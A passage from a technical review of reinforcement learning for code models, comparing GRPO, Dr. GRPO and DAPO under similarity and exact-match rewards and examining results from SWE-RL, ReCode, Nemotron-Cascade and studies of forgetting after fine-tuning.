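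The case for dropping σ seems stronger with similarity rewards. In a right-or-wrong group, a low σ means that few rollouts are in the minority, but in a similarity group it can mean that all the differences are trivial. Dr. GRPO would give the similarities from 0.90 to 0.93 advantages of only ±0.015 and ±0.005, about 90 times smaller than GRPO's. The widely spread similarities would get ±0.45 and ±0.15. However, the size of the update would again depend on the reward's scale, so multiplying similarity by 3.5 would make the update 3.5 times larger. Dr. GRPO would not correct the ranking either, and the wrong program in the four-rollout example would still have the highest advantage, at +1.36.

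Experiments have found only small differences in accuracy between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO. This gap is no larger than the variation between runs.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. RLOO's advantages are proportional to *rᵢ* − μ, so it also omits the division by σ. When a 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for passing every test, GRPO reached a pass@1 of 40.6% and RLOO 41.0%. When the reward was the share of tests passed, GRPO reached 40.9% and RLOO 40.8%. This graded reward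 sped up early learning much more under GRPO than under RLOO. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that dividing by σ amplifies partial credit when complete successes are rare.

### Groups in which every score is the same

If all the rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero and so is every *rᵢ* − μ. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all the advantages are 0. Apart from any KL penalty, the group has no effect on the weights, even though generating it took computation.

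This happens often with right-or-wrong rewards. If each rollout succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that the whole group agrees is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

Exact match makes the problem much worse, because a policy can solve a task many times without reproducing the reference. If 1% of its samples match the reference exactly, 92% of groups of eight contain no match, and even with groups of 64, 53% contain none. When Wei and colleagues replaced their similarity reward with exact match, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

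Before training, Wu and colleagues measured how many groups had no variation in reward, leaving out examples on which the model already earned the full correctness reward. The share was larger under EM*, their exact-match reward with a syntax check, than under ES*. Some of the variation under EM* is also of little use. If a group has seven valid programs that don't match the reference and one with a syntax error, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. The policy learns to avoid the syntax error, but not which of the seven is best.

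A similarity score almost always differs between rollouts unless their text is identical, so nearly every group produces an update. But these updates may not improve the model. Li, Liu and colleagues trained models with a graded reward, the share of tests passed, which gave more varied feedback than all-or-nothing test results. Among groups with any variation, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards. Yet the final models were no better overall. On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, pass@1 was 44.2% with the graded reward and 46.4% without it.

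To find out why, they took 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group passed every test. For each task, they made a single small update, which hardly changed the probability of a known correct solution. They then had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the failed programs into those that a small correction would fix and those with an unsuitable approach. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage. This second result depends on DeepSeek-R1's judgement, unlike the probability measurement.

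The four-rollout example has much the same conflict. But Li, Liu and colleagues compared partial credit with a test reward that their models could earn fairly often, so their results do not show that similarity is a worse reward than exact match. Where there are no tests and exact matches are rare, an imperfect ranking may still be better than almost no feedback.

### DAPO's changes, and what they do to a similarity reward

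Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, set out to reproduce DeepSeek's results in mathematics. Plain GRPO brought their 32-billion-parameter model to only 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same starting model. Their modified algorithm, DAPO, reached 50%. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |c_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|c_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

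with the condition that each group contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The advantage is the same as in GRPO, including the division by σ.

The table shows the score after each addition.

| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring truncated answers | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
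| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Each row includes the earlier changes, so the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added. Yu and colleagues give no separate figure for removing the KL penalty. Of the 20 points gained, 17 came from dynamic sampling and the two ways of handling very long answers. Those changes help least when the reward is continuous and the answers are short.

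**Higher upper clip.** With plain GRPO, the policy's answers to a prompt became nearly identical early in training, which left little to compare. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per batch of rollouts, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. They kept the lower limit at 0.2 and raised the upper one to 0.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128. After ten batches at the limit, its probability would have grown about 12-fold instead of 6-fold.

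Raising the upper clipping limit matters only if the algorithm makes several updates per batch, and Yu and colleagues made 16. Under a similarity reward, the higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further in rollouts that resemble the reference more than the group average does. The unusual but correct program with `sum` had a negative advantage, so the higher limit would not make it more likely.

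DAPO's dynamic sampling discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This requires more rollouts, but Yu and colleagues found that the model reached the same performance sooner because it needed fewer training steps.

A similarity reward has no clear line between right and wrong, so a developer has to choose a new condition for discarding groups. Counting only exact matches as right would discard nearly every group. Discarding groups with identical rewards is closer to the original purpose, but few groups would qualify, and most of those would consist of identical answers, as when the policy always reproduces the reference.

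That condition would also keep groups whose scores differ only in the third decimal place, and dividing by σ would give them full-sized advantages. As the policy's answers become more alike, a right-or-wrong reward gives more groups identical scores, and the updates stop. With a similarity reward, the updates continue and depend on smaller and smaller details of the text. Requiring a minimum spread of scores in each group would be a more suitable filter.

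**Token-level loss.** GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout before averaging across rollouts, so a token in a long answer has less weight than one in a short answer. A longer wrong answer can therefore receive a smaller penalty per token, which is the second bias Liu and colleagues describe. DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight. The change added one point on AIME, but Yu and colleagues valued it mainly for making training more stable. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO, which removes the same bias by dividing by a constant, made incorrect answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

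How much this matters depends on how widely the lengths vary. Under GRPO, a token in a 1,000-token answer has 16 times the weight of one in a 16,000-token answer. In the training by Wu and colleagues, the average output grew from about 300 tokens to about 400, and a token in an answer of the shorter length has only 1.33 times the weight of one in the longer. DAPO's equal weights also have a drawback with a similarity reward. Correct programs that are longer than the reference tend to score poorly, and DAPO drops the averaging that GRPO uses, which reduces the penalty on each of their tokens.

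**Overlong answers.** Yu and colleagues first penalized all answers that hit the length limit, which punished some sound reasoning for being long. Leaving those answers out of the update raised the score from 30% to 36%. They later added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480. This penalty is added to the reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

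A 400-token answer is about 2% of the length at which this penalty begins, so the penalty has no effect on tasks like those of Wu and colleagues unless the developer sets a much lower limit. Truncation could matter more for the method of Wei and colleagues, whose prompts contain whole files and whose context window holds 16,000 tokens. If the limit cuts off a reply before its edits are complete, the reply would presumably fail the format check and get −1, even if its reasoning was good.

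Yu and colleagues remove the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty was meant for trained reward models, which become unreliable on text unlike their training data. A rule that checks a final answer doesn't have this weakness, and dropping the penalty saves the memory the reference model needs.

The second argument is weaker for similarity rewards. The rule computes similarity accurately for any text, but similarity is only a rough guide to whether code works, and a policy that drifts far may produce text for which similarity is a poor guide. Wu and colleagues had already set β so low in their GRPO runs that removing the penalty changed little.

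### GRPO variants on code

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO and DAPO on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. Its version of DAPO removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. On LiveCodeBench v6, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 16.1% to 19.3% with GRPO and 20.4% with DAPO. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 34.1% to 35.6% with GRPO and 35.9% with DAPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model finished at 35.4% with GRPO and 36.9% with DAPO. DAPO peaked higher and sooner than GRPO, but its performance then fell sharply in long runs.

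Their own variant, MicroCoder-GRPO, scored 23.3%, 37.7% and 39.3% on the three models. It keeps the two changes from DAPO and sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, based on how varied the model's answers are. It also sets the advantage to zero for a random share of the answers that reach the length limit and are neither repetitive nor already known to be wrong. The share is limited because ignoring all truncated answers caused a rapid early gain followed by a decline.

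In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness of GRPO, which is that it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. They trained 3-billion-parameter models to write web interfaces in React, a JavaScript framework. Their variant adds penalties for particular lines, based on compiler errors, style warnings and another model's criticism. The penalty is largest on the faulty line and fades over the three lines on either side, so the rest of a long program isn't penalized for one mistake.

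With the default model, BoT-GRPO reached an 80% compile rate by step 40, while DAPO took 65 to 70 steps and GRPO took about 90. BoT-GRPO and DAPO ended at similar compile rates, between 88% and 94%. All the methods received the same reward information. Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so the exact speedups are uncertain. A character comparison also locates each difference from the reference, so a similarity reward could in principle supply penalties of this kind, but they did not test that.

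These comparisons all used rewards based on compiling or testing code. Wu and colleagues instead compared GRPO and DAPO under a similarity reward, and DAPO gave a higher pass@1 on one of their two models and the same on the other. Dynamic sampling and the overlong penalty probably contributed little to that gain, because the scores were continuous and the answers were short. The gain more likely came from the higher upper clipping limit, the token-level loss or ordinary variation between runs.

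## What models learned from similarity rewards

Most of the evidence on similarity rewards comes from two experiments in 2025. In SWE-RL, a Meta project released in February and later presented at NeurIPS, Wei and colleagues trained a large model to fix bugs in existing software. In ReCode, a project from Zhejiang University and Tencent released in June, Wu and colleagues trained two much smaller models to update code for new library versions. Both groups used text similarity as the reward during training but tested the models by running their code, so the reported gains are in working programs.

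### Fixing bugs with SWE-RL

Wei and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. For each bug, the model reasoned about the problem and wrote a set of edits. The reward was the difflib similarity ratio between those edits and the merged patch, or −1 if the format was wrong. Wei and colleagues scored about 819,000 rollouts this way over the 1,600 training steps.

Several earlier projects had trained open models for this kind of work using sample solutions from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wei and colleagues took their reinforcement learning data only from public repositories, so their model had no stronger one to imitate.

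With a search procedure called Agentless Mini, the trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The model first uses the project's list of files to pick those that probably need changing. It then writes up to 500 candidate patches for each issue and up to 30 tests that try to reproduce the bug. Agentless Mini uses the tests to rank the patches and submits one of them, so the evaluation relied heavily on running code, even though the training did not.

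The score depends heavily on the amount of sampling. With 30 tests and 20 patches per issue, it was 33.6%. It rose to 40.0% with 160 patches and 41.0% with 500. With 500 patches, going from one test to 20 raised the score from 38.8% to 41.0%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that so much sampling may be impractical where running a project's code takes substantial resources.

### How much of the gain was format

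The effect of the training is easier to see in a simpler evaluation, where the prompt contains the files that need changing and the model gets one attempt per issue. The table shows the results for four versions of the same model, including one that Wei and colleagues trained with an exact-match reward instead of a similarity reward. The last column is the number of issues fixed divided by the number of replies in the correct format.

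| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | Correct format (%) | Issues fixed (%) | Fixed, of those with correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.2 | 5.4 | 44 |
| SFT | over 95.6 | 29.6 | under 31 |
| RL, exact match | 94.2 | 29.0 | 31 |
| RL, similarity | 95.6 | 34.8 | 36 |

The rise from 5.4% to 34.8% is poor evidence that SWE-RL taught the model to repair code, because the untrained model failed mostly by not producing edits in the required format. It managed the format on 61 of the 500 issues and fixed 27 of them, a higher rate than any trained version achieved on its own correctly formatted replies. That higher rate doesn't show that training made the model worse at fixing bugs, since the untrained model probably got the format right more often on easy issues, where the files were short and the edit was small.

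The exact-match run gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from learning the format. Exact matches were rare, so most of what the model could learn from this reward was to avoid the −1 for a malformed reply. The model still reached 29.0%, so a reward that provided very little information about the content of the patch was enough to produce about 80% of the gain over the untrained model (23.6 of 29.4 points). The share due to format is probably a bit lower, since the occasional exact match would also have taught the model something about repair.

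This format is also harder to learn than putting an answer between two markers, because the model has to accurately copy the code it is replacing from a long prompt.

The remaining 5.8 points, or 29 issues, are the best estimate of what partial credit for similarity added. The two runs used the same setup and reached almost the same format accuracy, so format explains little of the difference. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the graded reward, which gives credit for partly correct patches and small improvements.

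The comparison with SFT gives a similar figure. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on issue-fixing data mixed with general coding and dialogue data. This model produced the right format slightly more often than the SWE-RL model but fixed 26 fewer of the 500 issues, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. If the issues were a random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, or somewhat less because both models attempted the same issues. SWE-RL's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

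### Updating library calls with ReCode

Wu and colleagues had no existing dataset of old and new code, so they made one. They searched the release notes of nine Python libraries for changes to particular functions. For each change, GPT-4 wrote two snippets that were supposed to do the same thing, one with the old interface and one with the new. Five students with a background in software checked that the new snippet used the updated function and was correct. If a snippet failed either check, they explained the error to GPT-4 and asked it to try again.

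The result was 1,786 pairs, from 85 for Jax, a library for numerical computing, to 274 for Scrapy, a library for collecting data from websites. Some changes were simple renamings. Others added a parameter or changed what a function accepts. For example, NumPy has deprecated the use of `np.cross`, which computes the cross product of two vectors, with two-dimensional vectors. The old snippet in one pair is:

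```python
a = np.array([1, 2])
b = np.array([3, 4])
result = np.cross(a, b)
```

The new snippet adds a zero to each vector, making them `[1, 2, 0]` and `[3, 4, 0]`, and leaves the last line alone.

This pair helps to explain why Wu and colleagues preferred similarity to tests. The old code still works, so it would pass a test of its behaviour. Checking that the old function's name is gone would catch outdated code when a function has been renamed, but here only the arguments change. Tests would also have required many different installations, a difficulty Wu and colleagues don't stress, because their data cover releases of NumPy from 1.3.0 to 2.2.0 and of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, from 1.0.0 to 2.6.0.

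The same pair shows a risk of using a reference without running it. The old code returns the number −2, while the new code returns the vector (0, 0, −2), so the two snippets are not equivalent, although the paper uses them as an example. A model that kept the original result by writing `np.cross(a, b)[2]` would get a slightly lower similarity score than one that copied the new code. One pair doesn't establish how common such errors are, but a test comparing the two outputs would have caught this one.

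Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder v1.5. To save computation, they used DoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. Training ran for 5,000 steps with a batch size of 8 and eight rollouts per prompt. The models went through the dataset about 22 times if the batch size refers to prompts, or about three times if it refers to rollouts.

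The reward fell during the first few hundred steps, mainly because the models followed the required format less often, and then began to rise. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the fall marks the start of exploration, in which a model abandons familiar behaviors before finding better ones. The reward curve alone isn't enough to distinguish this from ordinary disruption early in training.

### Results on CodeUpdateArena

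In training, the model rewrote old code, but in CodeUpdateArena it writes a new function after reading a description of a problem and a note about a changed function. The benchmark's updates are invented, so none appears in the 1,786 training pairs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the update note in every prompt.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | none | 59.1 | 72.5 |
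| | SFT | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| | ReCode, GRPO | 63.6 | 77.3 |
| | ReCode, DAPO | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | none | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| | SFT | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| | ReCode, GRPO | 74.6 | 82.1 |
| | ReCode, DAPO | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | none | 75.7 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none | 78.2 | 86.1 |

ReCode raised pass@1 by 4.5 to 11.4 points for both models under both algorithms. SFT helped Qwen2.5-Coder a little and made DeepSeek-Coder worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of task, since SFT trains a model to reproduce particular rewritten snippets, which carries over poorly to writing new functions.

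The pass@5 results suggest that ReCode helped the models solve new tasks, as well as making them more reliable at tasks they could already solve. After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-Coder solved about as many tasks in one attempt as it had in five before training. Its pass@5 score also rose by 8 points, so it solved some tasks that it had previously failed in all five attempts. However, five attempts are too few to show that the model could never have solved those tasks before training.

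Wu and colleagues emphasize that the small Qwen model overtook two models with 32 billion parameters. But it leads the stronger one by only half a point, or about three tasks if all 670 remained in the test set, and it is behind on pass@5. It is safer to say that the small model, which was trained on a closely related task, caught up with larger models that had no such training.

### Making use of the documentation

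Before training, the models often failed to use the right information in the prompt, ignoring the changed function or overlooking its new parameter. Wu and colleagues call this "laziness" and suggest that a model tends to rely on what it learned in pre-training when that conflicts with the prompt. They cite earlier research on question answering that found the same tendency.

One case involves an invented change to Python's `math.degrees`, which converts angles from radians to degrees. A new second parameter lets it also convert from gradians (400 gradians make a full turn). The task is to write a function that accepts an angle in either unit. The untrained model planned to do the conversion itself, multiplying gradians by 90/200. The correct factor is 180/200, so its answers would have been half the correct values. After training, the model wrote a single line that passed the angle and the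 unit to the updated `math.degrees`.

A similarity reward could encourage this behaviour. When the model rewrites old code, most of the text should stay the same, and the update note describes what should change. Rollouts that apply the note are usually closer to the reference than rollouts that leave the old call in place, so GRPO favours them and the model learns to look for the relevant instruction in the note. A model can apply that habit to an update it has never seen.

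Wu and colleagues support this explanation with individual cases but do not count how often the models ignored the documentation before and after training. The pass rate measures this only indirectly, because a test that checks the returned angle would also accept a hand-written conversion with the right factor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer mistakes of other kinds.

Most of the errors that remained after training were unrelated to library updates. For example, when asked to simulate a pendulum, the model wrote a function that took gravity, length and time as inputs but used none of them, and only multiplied the angle by its sine. Training on library migration probably would not teach the missing physics.

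Wu and colleagues wrote 20 questions, each involving several changed functions, to test whether the new behavior extended to harder prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 rose from 35% to 60% (from 7 questions to 12), compared with 65% for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. This agrees with the main result but adds little weight to it, because the test was small and written by the same people who designed the training.

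### Which part of the reward mattered

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder with five versions of the reward, using GRPO each time. Every version included the format reward. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Exact match | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| Exact match, syntax check | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Edit similarity | +5.4 | +5.2 |
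| Edit similarity, syntax check | +7.4 | +8.0 |

Replacing exact match with similarity raised pass@1 by 6.6 points without the syntax check and 6.3 points with it. Adding the syntax check raised pass@1 by 2.3 points with exact match and 2.0 points with similarity. Partial credit thus improved pass@1 about three times as much as the syntax check did. The main reason is probably that exact match leaves many groups without an update, as Wu and colleagues argue.

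The evidence for the syntax check is weaker. With 670 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate near 70% is about 1.8 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. The table also gives only one figure for each reward and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. But the gain appeared with both rewards and on both measures, and the check takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

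In SWE-RL, a reward that mainly taught the format was enough for most of the gain, but in ReCode, rewarding the format alone made the model slightly worse, because Qwen2.5-Coder could already follow the instructions and had nothing to gain from this reward. ReCode's improvement over the untrained model is therefore better evidence than SWE-RL's that a similarity reward can improve the code itself.

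Both projects found that similarity rewards beat exact-match rewards by about 6 points. The tasks, models and benchmarks differ so much that the similar size of the gains is probably a coincidence. Partial credit helps when few outputs match the reference exactly.

### Comparisons that are missing

The results show that similarity is better than exact match and, in these experiments, better than SFT. Neither group trained the same model with a reward based on running tests, so the results do not show whether similarity is better or worse than execution. The omission is understandable for SWE-RL, because the project was meant to avoid building test environments, and Wei and colleagues list execution as future work. A comparison would have been easier for ReCode, at least on the data where the old function no longer exists, because the snippets are short and self-contained. Ouyang and colleagues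 later compared the two kinds of reward on short programming problems and found that training with the similarity reward often did not improve the model.

The SFT baseline in ReCode is also hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues say little about how they trained it. Each entry in their dataset has an update note, old code and new code, but no reasoning. Unless they added some, SFT taught the models to answer with code alone, and the test prompt then asked for reasoning first. If SFT also used 5,000 steps of eight examples, the models saw every pair about 22 times, enough to encourage memorization. A shorter run, or one that included reasoning, might have done better. Wei and colleagues took more care over their SFT data, so their comparison deserves more weight.

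Wu and colleagues corrected the benchmark before using it. Some tests compared dictionaries with Python's `==` operator, which can fail when the dictionaries contain arrays. In one task, the prompt did not explain what a parameter was for. In another, the prompt called a unit "degrees" while the tests used "degree". The corrections were sensible and applied to all the models in the table. DeepSeek-Coder scored 59.1% on the corrected version, compared with 46.8% in the paper that introduced the benchmark. That 12.3-point difference is larger than any gain from training, so ReCode's scores are not comparable with results on the original version.

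Wu and colleagues tested only two models, both the same size, on Python code that mostly used data-science libraries, and they trained only a small set of added parameters. They name all of these as limitations. Larger models may already make better use of documentation, as the 32-billion-parameter models did without this training, and would then have less to learn from it.

### Later attempts

The closest thing to a replication of SWE-RL is an experiment in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*. The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned through SFT to write patches in the right format. They trained it with lexical similarity between patches, following Wei and colleagues, and added two rules: an unparseable patch scored −1, and a patch that left the code unchanged scored 0. They ran the model four times on SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results.

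Similarity training raised the share of issues fixed from 41.7% to 42.6% when the prompt contained the right files, and from 38.8% to 41.2% when it contained four files chosen by a retrieval system. These gains are far smaller than the 29 points in SWE-RL, as one would expect if most of that increase came from learning the format. They are also smaller than the 5.8-point difference between similarity and exact match. The NVIDIA model may have had less to gain, because it was already better at repair before this training than Wei and colleagues' model was after its own.

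The larger improvement with retrieved files may be partly due to the training data, which deliberately included irrelevant files in some prompts. With retrieved files, the share of issues that the model fixed at least once in four attempts barely changed, from 54.4% to 54.0%. The model became more consistent on issues it could already fix sometimes, but it did not fix a wider range of issues.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also tested a reward that counted similarity scores below 0.5 as 0. This raised the two results to 42.8% and 41.6%, and the researchers conclude that low similarity scores are unreliable guidance. This is plausible because a patch that shares less than half its text with the reference could be a different correct fix or a complete failure. But the improvements are only one or two issues out of 500, which is very little evidence.

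In the same experiment, results were slightly better when another language model judged whether two patches did the same thing. The follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), keeps that approach, with a 120-billion-parameter model as the judge, because most of its training problems still have no environment for running tests. Its gains are similar in size. The share of issues fixed rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with Agentless Mini, and from 49.8% to 50.8% with OpenHands, a system in which the model works as an agent.

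Research on software agents has largely moved to test-based rewards. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding agents for passing every test as a standard way to train them. Masud and colleagues still recommend similarity rewards for repairing security flaws, where a usable test signal is often missing.

Comparison with a known answer still has a clearer role in tasks that have essentially one right answer. *AiXapply* (2026) describes small models that insert a suggested edit into a complete file without changing anything else. In this task, a line that differs from the reference is nearly always a mistake, whereas in a bug fix it may be part of another correct solution. The researchers trained one model with GRPO and considered two rewards. One is all-or-nothing and compares code token by token, while the other compares individual lines and subtracts points for missing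 edits and, more heavily, for unwanted changes. They chose the graded reward for the model they released, for much the same reason as Wei and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, which is that an all-or-nothing score treats all failures alike.

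## General coding ability after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones, because training changes weights that the old tasks also depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A developer who trains a model to update library calls still wants it to write ordinary functions.

Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with a similarity reward preserved more of the model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning did. Experiments outside coding show the same pattern more convincingly. The comparisons on code are less well controlled, and part of the usual explanation for this pattern doesn't apply to similarity rewards.

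### HumanEval+ before and after ReCode

Wu and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval+ before and after training on library updates. The last column shows the change as a number of problems out of 164.

| Model | Training | HumanEval+ (%) | Change (points) | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | none | 84.1 | | |
| | SFT | 70.2 | −13.9 | 23 |
| | ReCode, GRPO | 82.3 | −1.8 | 3 |
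| | ReCode, DAPO | 81.7 | −2.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | none | 71.3 | | |
| | SFT | 64.0 | −7.3 | 12 |
| | ReCode, GRPO | 67.7 | −3.6 | 6 |
| | ReCode, DAPO | 68.9 | −2.4 | 4 |

Every trained model scored lower than its untrained version, so reinforcement learning reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

The paper gives Qwen2.5-Coder's drop after SFT as 11.7 points, but the two scores beside it differ by 13.9. The score of 70.2% is also slightly odd, because 115 correct answers out of 164 make 70.1% and 116 make 70.7%. Even a drop of 11.7 points is about 19 problems, compared with three or four after reinforcement learning, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

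For Qwen2.5-Coder, the SFT model solved 20 fewer problems than the GRPO model, a gap of 12.1 points that is probably not due to chance. The standard error is about 4.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and smaller in practice because both models attempted the same problems. For DeepSeek-Coder, the gap is only six problems, or 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues give one score per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

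DeepSeek-Coder's result raises another doubt, because its SFT version also scored 5.7 points lower on CodeUpdateArena. A model that forgets usually loses an old skill while gaining a new one, but this model got worse on both tests. It may have improved at rewriting old code, the task it was trained on, but neither test measures that. The SFT run may also have been a poor one, in which case a better run would have lowered the scores less.

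### SWE-RL on tasks other than bug fixing

Wei and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter model on a wider range of tasks. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 programming tasks that require several libraries, and the model gets either a short instruction or a detailed description. In CRUXEval, the model gets a short function and must work out the input from the output, or the output from the input. MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

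| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, short instruction | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, detailed description | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, find the input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, find the output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict scoring | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient scoring | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
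| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

After reinforcement learning, the model scored no lower on any test than before, and it solved 131 HumanEval+ problems, up from 125. The paper's abstract lists library use among five areas that improved, but both library-use scores were unchanged.

SFT slightly lowered all three scores for writing code, by five problems on HumanEval+ and by four and seven tasks on the two versions of BigCodeBench-Hard. But on CRUXEval, SFT produced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. The SFT data included written reasoning about each bug, and practice at reasoning step by step probably helps a model trace what a function does, whichever training method is used.

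Wei and colleagues say that SFT made the model worse on average. This depends on how MATH answers are scored and on whether one averages the five categories (writing functions, library use, code reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge) or the seven separate tests. In MATH, the model is told to give its result after the word "Answer:". Strict scoring accepts only that format, while lenient scoring also accepts a result in a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics.

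| Average | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories, strict MATH | 63.2 | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Five categories, lenient MATH | 64.7 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Seven tests, strict MATH | 58.0 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Seven tests, lenient MATH | 59.1 | 60.5 | 63.6 |

SFT lowers only the first of these averages. On about 18% of the MATH problems, the SFT model had the right answer but did not put it where the prompt asked. Under lenient scoring, it trails the reinforcement learning model by 2.0 points instead of 19.7, and the improvement from reinforcement learning shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8. SFT therefore mostly weakened the model's ability to follow formatting instructions rather than its mathematical ability, though this still matters to anyone whose software has to read the answer.

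The reinforcement learning model still scores higher than the SFT model on all four averages, although its reinforcement learning run used only bug fixes. To protect the SFT model's general ability, Wei and colleagues mixed its bug-fixing examples with the coding and general data that Meta had used for Llama 3.

In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues continued pre-training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 billion tokens, mostly pull requests. Like SFT, this trains the model to predict given text, but on a far larger scale. The model became good at fixing bugs for its size, scoring 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but they noticed that its general abilities had declined. They give no figures for the decline.

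*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports nearly unchanged scores on other benchmarks after its software-repair stage, which supports the finding that reinforcement learning on patches does little damage. These scores do not show whether SFT on the same patches would have done more damage.

### The same comparison outside code

Two research groups compared the methods more systematically in 2025, mostly on tasks other than coding. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), answering MMLU questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured how many percentage points each model lost on average across the tasks it had not been trained on, MATH and two safety tests. For SFT, they used only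 correct answers generated by the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the losses for the two largest models, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
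| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These differences are much larger than those on code, and they appear in all six rows. The averages may overstate the loss of problem-solving ability, since they include safety tests, which Chen and colleagues added because fine-tuning often erodes safe behavior.

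Comparing a single run of each method can mislead, since a developer can usually reduce forgetting by training less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and preserving old abilities. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. HumanEval was one of six benchmarks for the old abilities, so coding is only a small part of the measure.

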